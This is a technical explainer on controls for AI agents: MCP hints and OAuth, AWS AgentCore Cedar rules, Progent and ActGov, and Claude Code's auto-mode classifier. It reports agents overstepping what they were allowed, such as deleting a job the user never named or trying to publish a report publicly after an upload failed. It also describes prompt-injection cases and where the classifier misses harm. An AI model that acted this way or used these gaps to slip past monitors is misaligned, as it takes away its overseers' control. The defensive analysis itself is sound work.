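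A less restrictive approach is to track what has happened in the session. Once a tool has returned untrusted content, the host treats the session as tainted and blocks any action that could send data out, or requires a person to approve it. The host is well placed to run this check because it connects to all the servers. But the check depends on what each tool can do, and the four hints do not provide enough of that information. None of them marks private data, and `openWorldHint` does not distinguish between reading from outside sources and sending data to them. The check must also cover the host's built-in tools, because an agent with an unrestricted shell needs little else to leak data.

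### Proposals for trust and sensitivity annotations

Several open proposals would supply some of the missing information. Engineers at GitHub and OpenAI wrote the main one, SEP-1913 (Trust and Sensitivity Annotations), after finding gaps while running MCP in production. A November 2025 summary in the discussion of SEP-1862 describes labels for both tools and the results they return. The labels could mark a result as sensitive or private, as coming from an open source, or as showing signs of malicious activity. Sensitivity labels would persist through the session, so a host could apply them to later calls.

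SEP-1862 (Tool Resolution) addresses the worst-case problem. Before running a tool, the client would send the server the intended arguments and receive annotations for that particular call. The server could then label a file tool read-only for a read and destructive for a deletion. These annotations would still be the server's own claims, so Spahr-Summers's objection applies to them too.

Neither proposal is part of the protocol. Both were still drafts in mid-July 2026, according to MCP's list of proposals under discussion, and MCP's list of changes for the 28 July version includes no new tool annotations. An interest group led by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI is reviewing the proposals together. Its charter, which MCP published in April 2026, lets it make recommendations but not binding decisions. The group has yet to settle some basic questions, such as whether annotations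 should be able to change between calls.

### Tokens and scopes

Authorization controls what a client can do on a server, and the server can enforce it, unlike a hint. MCP uses OAuth, a standard that lets an application act for a user without learning the user's password. MCP's *Authorization* (2026) specification makes authorization optional. Remote servers that support it should follow the specification, while local servers that use standard input and output should take credentials from their environment instead.

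A typical login works like this:

1. The client sends a request without credentials. The server refuses with status 401 and tells the client where to find the details of its authorization server, the service that handles logins. It can also name the permission the client needs, such as `files:read`. OAuth calls such a permission a scope.
2. The client opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser, and the user approves the access.
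3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a code.
4. The client exchanges the code for an access token, and includes the token in every later request to the MCP server.

Suppose the agent then tries to save a file with a token that covers only `files:read`. The server should reply:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="files:write",
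                         error_description="File write permission required"
```

A client acting for a user should now request a token with both the old scope and the new one, a procedure called step-up authorization. This lets the user start by granting only read access and decide about write access when the agent first needs it. The tool list can vary with these scopes but not with earlier requests over the same connection, so a server can't reveal a tool just because the agent called another one first.

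A scope authorizes a kind of action rather than each individual action. Once a user grants `files:write`, the token works both for the file the user wanted to change and for one the agent overwrites by mistake, so OAuth alone will not stop most overeager actions. Scopes can also be too broad. The NSA describes how GitHub's MCP server received blanket permission to read and write across a user's public and private repositories, which allowed malicious tools to copy private content into public ones. The agency also found that many MCP implementations have no authentication.

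### The issuer check and the confused deputy

A client that uses many MCP servers may deal with many authorization servers, and an attacker may control one of them. In a mix-up attack, the attacker gets the client to send it a code or token that an honest authorization server issued. Lauber (2026) proposed a defence in March 2026, and the July revision adopted it. Before it sends the user to log in, the client records the identity of the authorization server it expects. When the response arrives, the client checks the `iss` (issuer) value, which identifies the server that actually sent it:

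| Expected server's metadata promises `iss` | Response contains `iss` | What the client must do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer |
| Yes | No | Reject the response |
| No | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer |
| No | No | Proceed |

The two values must match exactly, so even an extra slash at the end counts as a difference. The last row leaves a gap because the client has nothing to compare. This can happen because including `iss` is only a SHOULD for authorization servers, though the maintainers expect to make it a MUST in a future version.

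Another risk is the confused deputy problem, in which an attacker gets a program to misuse authority that the attacker lacks. The Model Context Protocol (2025) describes this risk for an MCP server that acts as a proxy for another company's service. The proxy uses one fixed identity with that service for all its clients. After a user consents once, the service may store the consent in a browser cookie. If a malicious client then registers with the proxy and starts a login, the service can recognize the proxy's identity and skip the consent page. The attacker then gets an authorization code, even though the user never approved the malicious client.

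To prevent this, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) require such a proxy to get the user's consent for each client that registers this way. A related rule limits each token to one server. The client must name the server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens meant for other servers. A server that calls another service must use a separate token and must not forward the one it received from the client.

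Prompt injection resembles the confused deputy problem, with the agent as the deputy. The agent holds a genuine token from a user who approved the access, so its requests pass all these checks even when an attacker's text prompted them.

### "Delete 3 files?"

A server can use a mid-call question (elicitation) as a check of its own. Suppose an agent calls a tool named `delete_files` with three paths. In this example, adapted from Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, the server deletes nothing yet and returns this result:

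```json
{
  "requestState": "AEAD-protected opaque state",
  "inputRequests": {
    "confirm": {
      "params": {
        "message": "Delete 3 files?",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "required": ["confirmed"],
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "confirmed": { "type": "boolean" } }
        },
        "mode": "form"
      },
      "method": "elicitation/create"
    }
  },
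  "resultType": "input_required"
}
```

If the user agrees, the client repeats the call with the answer attached:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 8,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_files",
    "arguments": { "paths": ["a", "b", "c"] },
    "inputResponses": {
      "confirm": {
        "action": "accept",
        "content": { "confirmed": true }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "AEAD-protected opaque state"
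  }
}
```

The server has to check both the user's action and the value of `confirmed`, because a user could submit the form (`accept`) with `confirmed` set to false. *Elicitation forms and confirmations*, a guide for the MCP server library django-stateless-mcp, advises developers to treat anything except an explicit acceptance as a refusal. It recommends using the confirmation question together with `destructiveHint`. The hint lets the client add its own warning, while the server's code enforces the confirmation.

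The `requestState` text needs protection because it passes through the client. In Körbächer's example, it records the step the server has reached and the files to delete. A malicious client able to edit the text could mark the confirmation as complete and substitute a different file. The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) specification therefore tells servers to treat the returned text as if an attacker had written it. If the text affects authorization, access to resources or the server's logic, the server must use cryptography to detect changes and must reject any text that fails the check. *The New MCP Specification*, an analysis by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri for the security company Akamai, points out that each developer must choose the method.

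A client could also reuse a genuine confirmation. To limit this, the server should include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a summary of the original request in the protected text. The server then rejects a confirmation for deleting three files if it arrives with a different list. The same user could still send the same confirmation twice before it expires, so a server that must act only once has to keep its own record of used confirmations.

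A confirmation question such as "Delete 3 files?" gives the number of files but not their names, so a user can't tell whether the agent picked the right ones. The server also receives no proof that a person answered, because a client could fill in `"confirmed": true` automatically. Some clients cannot show such questions, and a server must not send one to a client that has not declared support for them. Körbächer recommends that the server then refuse any destructive operation that needs confirmation.

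## Rules enforced at the tool gateway: Amazon's AgentCore Policy

A confirmation question such as "Delete 3 files?" protects only the server whose developer wrote it. A company whose agents use dozens of tools may prefer to set its limits in one place, at a gateway. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a policy engine for the gateway, called Policy in AgentCore. It is part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a group of cloud services for running agents.

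AWS released Policy in preview on 2 December 2025 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*, 2025) and in full on 3 March 2026, in thirteen regions (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). AWS's current guide, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, also covers rules that depend on earlier actions in a session or on scores from content filters. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes another AWS service, Greenlight, which uses automated reasoning to enforce companies' rules and block tool calls that violate them.

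### The path of one call

A company stores its rules in a policy engine and attaches the engine to an AgentCore Gateway. Suppose a retailer's support agent then tries to refund $120 to a customer:

1. The harness sends the gateway an MCP tool call, along with an access token that identifies the caller.
2. The gateway gives the policy engine the caller's identity (the principal), the tool (the action), the gateway itself (the resource) and the call's arguments (part of the context).
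3. The policy engine evaluates the rules and returns ALLOW or DENY.
4. If the answer is ALLOW, the gateway forwards the call to the refund tool. If it is DENY, the tool never runs. The gateway logs the decision in either case.

The identity is more reliable than the arguments. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the identity comes from the token, which the model can't alter, while the model writes the arguments. A rule can restrict arguments to permitted values but can't verify that they are true. The engine also needs the whole request, because MCP's routing headers carry the tool's name but not the refund amount.

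The gateway also applies the rules when an agent requests a list of tools. At that point it has the caller's identity but not the arguments the agent will use, so it leaves out only the tools that the rules would deny whatever the arguments. A refund tool with a $500 limit stays on the list because the rules could allow some calls to it.

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) point out in *guardscope* that a control can evaluate only the actions that reach it, so a gateway's rules cover only the calls that pass through the gateway.

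### A refund rule in Cedar

AWS developed the rule language, Cedar, and released it as open source. Each Cedar rule either permits or forbids something. It names the principal, action and resource it applies to, and can add conditions. The following rule, adapted from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, lets a support agent issue refunds below $500:

```cedar
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
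  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:eu-west-1:123456789012:gateway/refund-gateway"
)
when {
  context.input.amount < 500 &&
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent"
};
```

The conditions require an amount under 500 and a token with the username `refund-agent`. The long text after `resource` is the gateway's address within AWS. The action combines the name under which the company added the tool to the gateway with the tool's own name. AWS's *Policy Integration Examples* specifies three underscores between these names, but the refund example in the AWS guide has two.

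The company might also want to stop refunds on old orders. If the tool takes the order's date as an argument, a second rule can forbid refunds more than 90 days after that date:

```cedar
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___process_refund",
  resource
)
when {
  context.input.orderDate.offset(duration("90d")) < context.system.now
};
```

Cedar evaluates every rule that applies to the request and combines the results in a fixed way:

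1. If any forbid rule matches, the decision is DENY.
2. If no forbid rule matches and at least one permit rule does, the decision is ALLOW.
3. If no rule matches, the decision is DENY.

The order of the rules makes no difference, and an engine without any rules denies everything. With the two rules above, four calls by `refund-agent` would have these results:

| Amount | Age of order | Permit matches? | Forbid matches? | Decision |
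|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | 10 days | Yes | No | ALLOW |
| $650 | 10 days | No | No | DENY |
| $120 | 120 days | Yes | Yes | DENY |
| $500 | 10 days | No | No | DENY |

The last row shows how easily a rule can differ from what its author meant. The AWS guide describes its refund limit as "$500 or less", but `< 500` excludes a refund of exactly $500. The tool in AWS's tutorial takes whole dollars, so the largest refund the rule allows is $499. A company that wants to allow $500 has to write `<= 500`.

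The 90-day rule has a different weakness, which is that the model supplies the order date. If the model gives the wrong date, Cedar will evaluate the rule correctly and still reach the wrong result. The refund tool should look up the order date itself.

### Checking the rules before they take effect

Administrators can write rules in Cedar themselves or describe them in English and have a language model translate them. AgentCore checks each translation against a schema built from the descriptions of the MCP tools, to confirm that the rule refers only to tools and arguments that exist. It then uses Cedar Analysis, which turns rules into mathematical formulas, to search for logical errors. AWS reports that feeding these errors back to the model makes its translations significantly more accurate, but gives no figures.

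In AWS's examples, the analysis finds a rule that can never permit anything because it requires a customer's tier to be both gold and platinum, and another that permits every order because it accepts quantities of at least 100 or less than 100. It can also find errors that come from a combination of rules. If one rule permits gold customers' refunds below $100, but another forbids gold and platinum customers' refunds below $500, gold customers can't get any refund. When someone attaches a faulty set of rules to a gateway, the operation fails and returns a description of the problem.

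The analysis can also compare two versions of a rule. In one example, a discount rule excludes limited-edition products, and an administrator adds a condition that limits the exclusion to orders above 200 units. The analysis reports the new version as more permissive, although the extra condition may make it look stricter. The new version permits a discount on 73 limited-edition items, which the old one would have blocked.

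These checks find rules that contradict themselves or each other, but they don't catch a consistent rule that sets the wrong limit. The refund rule with `< 500` is consistent, so a person still has to notice that it excludes a refund of exactly $500.

### Rules that depend on earlier calls

An ordinary Cedar rule considers only the current request, so an agent could issue ten $400 refunds in a row and each would pass. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules that also consider earlier events in the session. Companies write them in Dogwood, an open-source language that accepts every valid Cedar rule and adds new kinds of condition.

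For instance, a company might allow refunds of any size if a manager has approved them. This rule adapts AWS's example, which concerns the sale of shares:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___process_refund",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h
    AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___approve_refund"::response{
      eventResource:   resource,
      input.orderId:   context.input.orderId,
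      input.amount:    context.input.amount,
      output.approved: true
    }
};
```

The rule permits a refund only if the approval tool has returned `approved: true` for the same order and amount within the past hour. The engine can't check whether a person gave the approval, so the approval tool must ensure that one did. One approval could also allow several identical refunds within the hour, unless the company adds a rule to limit how many can be made.

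Rules like this let a gateway involve people even though Cedar can only allow or deny requests. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends sorting actions into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead without review, medium-risk actions go ahead with the operator's knowledge, and high-risk or irreversible actions need explicit approval.

Dogwood can also count earlier actions or add up their amounts, which would stop the series of $400 refunds. But a rule can cover at most the past 24 hours, so it can't enforce a monthly budget. The limits apply to each session separately, and the caller supplies the session identifier, so the limits don't cap a caller's total activity. If an administrator adds or changes a temporal rule, AgentCore ends the active sessions, because their recorded history no longer fits the current rules. Before enforcing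 a temporal rule, a company can run it in a mode that only logs its decisions.

According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, Dogwood conditions can also use a guardrail's score, such as an estimate of how likely some text is to be a prompt attack. The engine applies the score threshold the same way every time, but an inaccurate score can still lead to a wrong decision.

### The case for fixed rules

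AWS argues that developers should treat the language model as untrusted, because a prompt injection can defeat limits set in the system prompt or through training. Checks written into each tool are more robust, but they become hard to audit when scattered across many services. Requiring human approval for every call would take away the agent's autonomy.

A policy engine at the gateway avoids these problems for any limit that a rule can express. If an attacker's email leads the agent to request a $5,000 refund, a Cedar rule that allows only refunds under $500 will still block it. Auditors can read the rule and work out how it will apply before the agent makes any calls. Cedar also has no loops, so evaluation always finishes, usually in time proportional to the size of the input.

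AWS states that Cedar gives identical requests the same decision regardless of the state of the system, which is true only if the request includes everything the rules depend on. Under the 90-day rule, the same call can be allowed one day and denied the next, and temporal rules also depend on the session's history. Anyone who has that information can still predict the decisions.

The main limit is what a rule can refer to. Ordinary Cedar rules can use the caller's identity, the tool's name, its arguments and the time. They could stop an agent from looking up another customer's data if the token identified the customer the agent was serving. They can't check whether a complaint justifies a refund, and a $120 refund the customer never asked for would pass the rule above.

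### How many security instructions a built-in control could enforce

Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, tested this limit on instructions that developers had already written. Developers give Claude Code plain-language instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, which the model interprets. Claude Code also has built-in controls that don't rely on the model, such as sandbox settings and permission rules that block a command. Yan measured how many of the security instructions these controls could fully enforce without extra code.

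A permission rule can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that exact command. The controls can't enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens" because they can check commands and file paths but not whether a file contains a secret. The two instructions look equally firm, and a developer reading the file can't tell from it that only the first could be enforced.

The corpus consisted of 481 public files from a GitHub search in August 2026. A script extracted 4,661 lines and sentences that contained words such as "must" or "never". A language model labelled 870 of them as security rules and found a matching control for 144 of those, or 16.6%.

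Two security practitioners then labelled 180 of the extracts without seeing the model's answers or each other's. The model had classed 60 of these as unrelated to security, 60 as security rules without a match and 60 as security rules with one. After the practitioners' disagreements were resolved, only 21 of the model's 60 matches (35%) stood. The model had often identified a command that a control could block but missed a condition in the rule. For example, a permission rule can block `npm publish`, but it can't enforce "run npm publish only when cutting a release".

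Yan's main estimate, based on these human labels, is that 4.4% of the security rules had a matching control, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6% to 6.7%. The calculation corrects both of the model's judgements:

- **Matches:** 35% of 144 is about 50 rules.
- **Security rules:** 89.4% of the 870 were correct, but the model found only 67.2% of all the security rules among the extracts. The corrected total is 870 × 0.894 / 0.672 ≈ 1,157.
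- **Share with a match:** 50 / 1,157 ≈ 4.4%.

The human labels are better evidence that the share is low than that it is exactly 4.4%. The practitioners agreed on 111 of the 115 extracts that both considered security rules, but they followed the same written guide. Yan acknowledges that this shows others could reproduce the labels using that guide, but does not show that the guide defines a match correctly. Under a looser standard, which counted a control if it could target the right command, path or domain, the share was 14.3%.

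The estimate also depends on there being no matches among the 120 extracts where the model had also found none. Each of these extracts stood for many others, so a single match could have changed the estimate substantially. A match among the 60 security rules would have counted as about 12 rules and raised the estimate by about one percentage point. A match among the 60 extracts that the model considered unrelated to security would have counted as about 63 and more than doubled the estimate. The confidence interval can't account for this, because it comes from resampling labels that include no such match.

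The files were not a random sample of CLAUDE.md files, and the script missed about a third of the security rules in 50 files that one practitioner read in full. Yan repeated the measurement on a second collection, where the model found matches for 25.1% of 773 rules, but no human labelled those results.

The study measured Claude Code's controls, so its percentages don't apply directly to AgentCore. Cedar can compare amounts and identities, and a retailer's refund limits may be easier to express as rules than a programmer's instructions. A team can also write extra checks, such as a scanner for secrets, which Yan did not count. But a gateway has similar limits. For example, it can't enforce "only when cutting a release" unless the request or the session's history shows that a release is under way.

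### Rules for a single task: Progent and ActGov

A company-wide rule has to permit everything any legitimate task might need, so the support agent can refund any order below $500 even if the conversation is about only one order. Two research systems, Progent (2025) and ActGov (2026), try to restrict an agent to what its current task requires.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, describe Progent as a system that represents the permitted tool calls with rules over tool names and arguments. When the rules change, Progent uses an SMT solver to determine whether the change allows more calls or fewer. An SMT solver is a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. In this case, it can look for a call c that the new rules permit and the old ones did not:

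∃c. P_new(c) ∧ ¬P_old(c)

If the new rules allow no call that the old ones forbade, the change can't have given the agent any new power. If the old rules let an agent email only two colleagues and the new ones let it email anyone, the solver would find a call that emails a third address.

Zhang and colleagues object that automatically generated permissions of this kind are not rigorously checked for gaps and conflicts before deployment. Toyoda and colleagues cite an adaptive test of Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents that use tools. In an adaptive test, the attack takes the defence into account. Progent's defence held, but the test used only one attack template, so it is weak evidence about how Progent would fare against a persistent attacker.

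ActGov combines rules for the current task with general rules that a language model drafts before deployment. The model works from the tools' specifications, records of harmless tasks and records of attacks that succeeded. The finished set has three layers:

- **Task permissions** limit the agent to the tools and resources that the user's request needs.
- **Hard invariants** apply to every task, such as a ban on sending data out because of instructions in untrusted content.
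- **Procedural obligations** require a further step in uncertain cases, for example when it is unclear where an argument came from.

The rules don't process the conversation directly. ActGov first reduces each proposed call and its context to a record r with a fixed set of fields, each of which has a limited number of possible values. This makes the rules small enough for a solver called Z3 to check against safety requirements that the developers set in advance. For each requirement A, Z3 searches for a valid record r and a decision v that follow the rules P but violate the requirement:

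∃r, v. Domain(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v)

If the Z3 solver finds an example, the language model revises the rules. If Z3 finds none for any requirement, an administrator reviews the rules and ActGov freezes them. Z3 does not run while the agent works, so it does not slow the agent down.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send an invoice to an accountant at a given address. ActGov records that the task permits the email tool, that the call sends data out and that the address came from the user. The rules allow the call. If the address had come from an untrusted email, one field in the record would differ and the rules could block the call. An ordinary Cedar rule can't distinguish these cases because the request doesn't include the address's origin. CaMeL, a design covered later, is also based on rules about where data came from.

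Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov with several models on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. They report that it consistently made prompt injections less successful while preserving the agent's ability to complete its tasks, and that it significantly outperformed existing defences. The tests assumed that the user's request was trustworthy and that attacks arrived through tool results, so they don't show how well ActGov would stop overeager actions. Its rules improve through exposure to earlier attacks, so its performance against unfamiliar ones matters most.

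ActGov also depends on a language model while the agent is running. Software can fill in some fields, such as whether the task permits a tool, but a model has to judge others, including where an argument came from. Zhang and colleagues limit the model to choosing from predefined values and leave the final decision to the rules. Z3's proof covers those rules but not the accuracy of the records. If the model wrongly records an attacker's address as one the user supplied, the rules can allow the call even though they meet every requirement that Z3 checked.

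## A classifier that reviews each action: Claude Code's auto mode

A permission rule can block a named command, but it can't determine whether a user's request covers that command. Claude Code used to leave that decision to the user by default, asking for approval before it ran a command or modified a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97%.

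### Approval fatigue

Anthropic attributes these numbers to approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying attention to what they are approving. The approval rate alone can't establish that, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% concerned harmless commands. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But people also reject plans because they would prefer a different one, so the gap is weak evidence of how closely they look for danger.

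In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python to run anything, which is nearly as broad. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

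A sandbox also reduces prompts, but someone has to configure it for each new capability, and tasks that need the network or the host machine break the isolation. Auto mode is meant for people who would otherwise turn the prompts off. A grader, which Anthropic calls the transcript classifier, makes the decision instead of the user. Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) covered the launch on 24 March 2026. Auto mode was at first a research preview for Team plan customers, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* advised them to keep using it in isolated environments.

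### Which actions reach the classifier

Claude Code sorts proposed actions into three tiers, and only the third involves the classifier:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read files, search text or navigate code, run without review. So do commands that match a narrow rule written by the user, such as one that allows a code formatter.
2. Edits to files inside the project directory also run without review. Developers normally keep a project under version control, so they can inspect the changes later and undo them.
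3. Everything else goes to the classifier. This includes shell commands, web requests, calls to external tools, file operations outside the project, and the creation of subagents, which are further agents that handle part of a task.

The first tier would leave a large gap if it included the broad rules that many users have written, so in auto mode Claude Code suspends any rule it recognizes as allowing arbitrary code to run. It restores these rules when the user leaves that mode. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such rules will always be incomplete. Narrow rules stay in force and can still allow a command with a harmful argument. To close this gap, a company can have the classifier review almost every shell command, but each command then has to wait for a decision.

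Anthropic has since made exceptions to the tiers. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, changes to certain protected files go to the classifier even if they are inside the project or match a rule that allows them. Claude Code asks the user the first time an agent tries to use its file tools to read something outside its working directories. The developer of an MCP tool can also mark it as requiring user interaction, in which case a person has to answer and the classifier can't approve the call.

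The second tier saves the most time, because coding agents mostly edit files. It also relies on the assumption that a changed file does no harm until someone has had a chance to review it. That is true of most source code, but not of a file that another system reads and acts on immediately.

### Two stages

The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default. It works in two stages:

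1. The model reads the conversation and the proposed action and answers with a single yes or no. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking. If it doesn't object, the action runs.
2. If it objects, the model reads the same input again with a different final instruction, which asks it to reason carefully before deciding. Claude Code blocks the action only if the model objects again.

The classifier has two stages because reasoning about every action would be slow and take a lot of compute, but never reasoning would block too much harmless work. The second stage does the reasoning, and it runs only on the small share of actions that the first stage flags. The two prompts are identical except for the last instruction, so the second stage can reuse almost all the processing from the first.

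The second stage receives only the actions that the first stage flagged, so it can release some of those but cannot block an action that the first stage let through. Adding it can therefore only lower the false-positive rate and raise the miss rate.

### What counts as authorization

The classifier's prompt is a fixed template with sections that users can edit. One section lists the code repositories, domains and cloud storage that the classifier should trust. By default, it trusts only the working directory and the remote copies of the repository that were configured when the session started. The other sections list what to block and what to exempt. At launch, the block list had more than twenty rules against actions such as destroying data, disabling logs, searching for credentials and deploying to production without review.

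The template tells the classifier to judge what an action would do, not how the command looks. If the agent joins several commands together, the classifier treats them as one action. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier judges the contents of the script.

The classifier then has to decide whether the user authorized that effect. Under the template, anything the agent chooses for itself counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. In one example from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The classifier should block this, because the user never identified that job and it might belong to someone else.

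Anthropic's configuration guide now sets out four levels of precedence:

1. Hard blocks apply whatever the user has said. The built-in one covers sending private data to outsiders.
2. Soft blocks cover other destructive or risky actions.
3. Exceptions override soft blocks for routine cases.
4. An explicit request from the user overrides any soft block that remains, but only if it describes the exact action the agent is about to take.

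A force push replaces the history of a shared branch and can erase other people's work. A request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force push. Neither does "you can force-push", because the user also has to name what makes the action dangerous, in this case the branch. An approval normally covers only one action, so a second force push would need another approval.

Users can also set limits by stating them in the conversation. If someone writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier should block deployments until a later message lifts the restriction, even if the agent decides the review is over. But the classifier keeps no separate record of these limits and checks the conversation for them each time. When Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space, it can remove the message that set the limit. Anthropic tells users who need a guarantee to write a deny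 rule instead.

A deny rule is more reliable than a hard block. A hard block is a sentence in a prompt, and a model decides whether an action fits it. Claude Code matches deny rules against the command before it consults the classifier, so they work like a policy engine. The distinction matters to companies because an employee can add a personal exception that overrides one of the company's soft blocks, but not its deny rules.

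### Hiding the agent's reasoning

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or any tool results. Anthropic removes the prose so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. An agent about to delete a file might write that the user implicitly approved it earlier, or that the file is definitely its own. Such claims can be sincere but wrong, and a classifier that reads them may repeat the agent's mistake. Without them, the classifier has to compare the action with what the user wrote.

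Most hostile text enters a session through tool results. Suppose a file instructs the agent to post the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent obeys. The classifier never reads the file, so the instruction can't influence it directly, and it can still detect that the user didn't ask for passwords to go to an outside address. The agent does read the file, so the separate probe that scans tool results still matters. To succeed, an attack has to get past that probe, redirect the agent, and produce an action that the classifier accepts.

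The drawback is that the classifier often can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job `abc123`, which the user never mentioned, the classifier has no way to determine whether the agent found that name in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. It also can't check the list to find out who owns the job. Anthropic accepts this in return for better protection from prompt injection.

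The classifier performed worse on Anthropic's collection of real overeager actions when it also read the agent's prose and the tool results. Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less opportunity to influence the decision. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Anthropic published no figures for these comparisons, so outsiders can't judge how large the differences were.

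A classifier that can't read the agent's reasoning will miss an agent that reveals a bad intention there while its actions look harmless. Catching that would take a second monitor that reads the reasoning. The classifier can, however, catch an agent that hides its intentions in its reasoning, because the agent still has to propose the harmful action.

Anthropic has restored some of the missing context since the launch. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether a code upload's destination is public, private or trusted. These facts are safer than ordinary tool results because the harness collects them for a fixed purpose. The classifier now reads the project's CLAUDE.md file, which helps it apply local rules such as "never force push". That file often comes with the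 repository, so the classifier's input can include text that the user didn't write.

### Work handed to subagents

Delegation creates a problem for a classifier that relies on the user's messages. A subagent receives its instructions from the main agent, and they appear in the subagent's conversation where the user's message would normally be. If the main agent decided on its own to delete a database and delegated the job, the deletion would look fully authorized.

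Claude Code therefore applies the classifier at three points. Before the subagent starts, the classifier can still compare the assigned task with the real user's request, and it can refuse the delegation. While the subagent works, its actions go through the same tiers and rules as the main agent's. When it finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, because a web page or file could have redirected it along the way. If this last review finds a problem, the main agent still receives the subagent's report, with a security warning at the top. The subagent has already acted by then, so the warning can only protect later steps.

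### After a denial

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the denial as a tool result. It includes a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. In one case at Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the user decided what to do next.

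Because the agent can continue after a block, a mistaken one usually leads to one extra attempt instead of ending the session. At the 0.4% false-positive rate Anthropic measured in March, an agent making 500 harmless calls would face about two mistaken blocks.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. The classifier's errors usually aren't independent, which makes three mistaken blocks in a row more likely. Anthropic notes that repeated blocks tend to mean that the classifier lacks some information about the company's systems, and that gap will remain until someone changes the settings.

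In March 2026, Claude Code ended an unattended run that reached either limit, because there was no user to ask. It now refuses the action and lets the agent continue, so a few mistaken blocks don't make a long job fail. But Anthropic described the limits as the backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want, and they no longer stop an unattended agent from trying again.

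If the classifier doesn't return a usable verdict, Claude Code blocks the action. An outage therefore interrupts the agent's work but doesn't let unreviewed actions through.

### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three datasets. It used the first, 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, to measure how often the classifier blocked harmless work. The second contained 52 real overeager actions, which employees had either refused at the time or flagged afterwards. The third contained 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out, many of them disguised.

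| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

These figures show what the second stage adds. Let m₁ be the first stage's miss rate, and m₂ the share of correctly flagged actions that the second stage releases by mistake. The overall miss rate is

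m = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

For the overeager actions, 0.17 = 0.066 + 0.934 × m₂, so the second stage wrongly releases about 11% (m₂) of those the first stage caught. Among harmless actions, the second stage reduces the share blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, releasing about 95% of the first stage's false alarms. It is therefore good at telling false alarms from real ones, but the overeager actions it releases make up more than half of the final misses.

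Anthropic treats the 17% miss rate as the most realistic measure of the remaining risk. The classifier missed about nine of 52 dangerous actions, and with so small a sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

The rate could also be too low for two reasons. Anthropic adjusted the first stage using these same 52 cases and compared different inputs for the classifier on its collection of overeager actions, so the design may suit them better than new ones. The dataset also includes only actions that somebody noticed. It leaves out any mistake subtle enough to escape the employee and every later review, and a classifier might well miss such mistakes too.

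When Anthropic examined the misses, it found that the classifier had usually identified the danger, such as deleting something or overwriting history, but had accepted weak evidence of the user's consent. In one example, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

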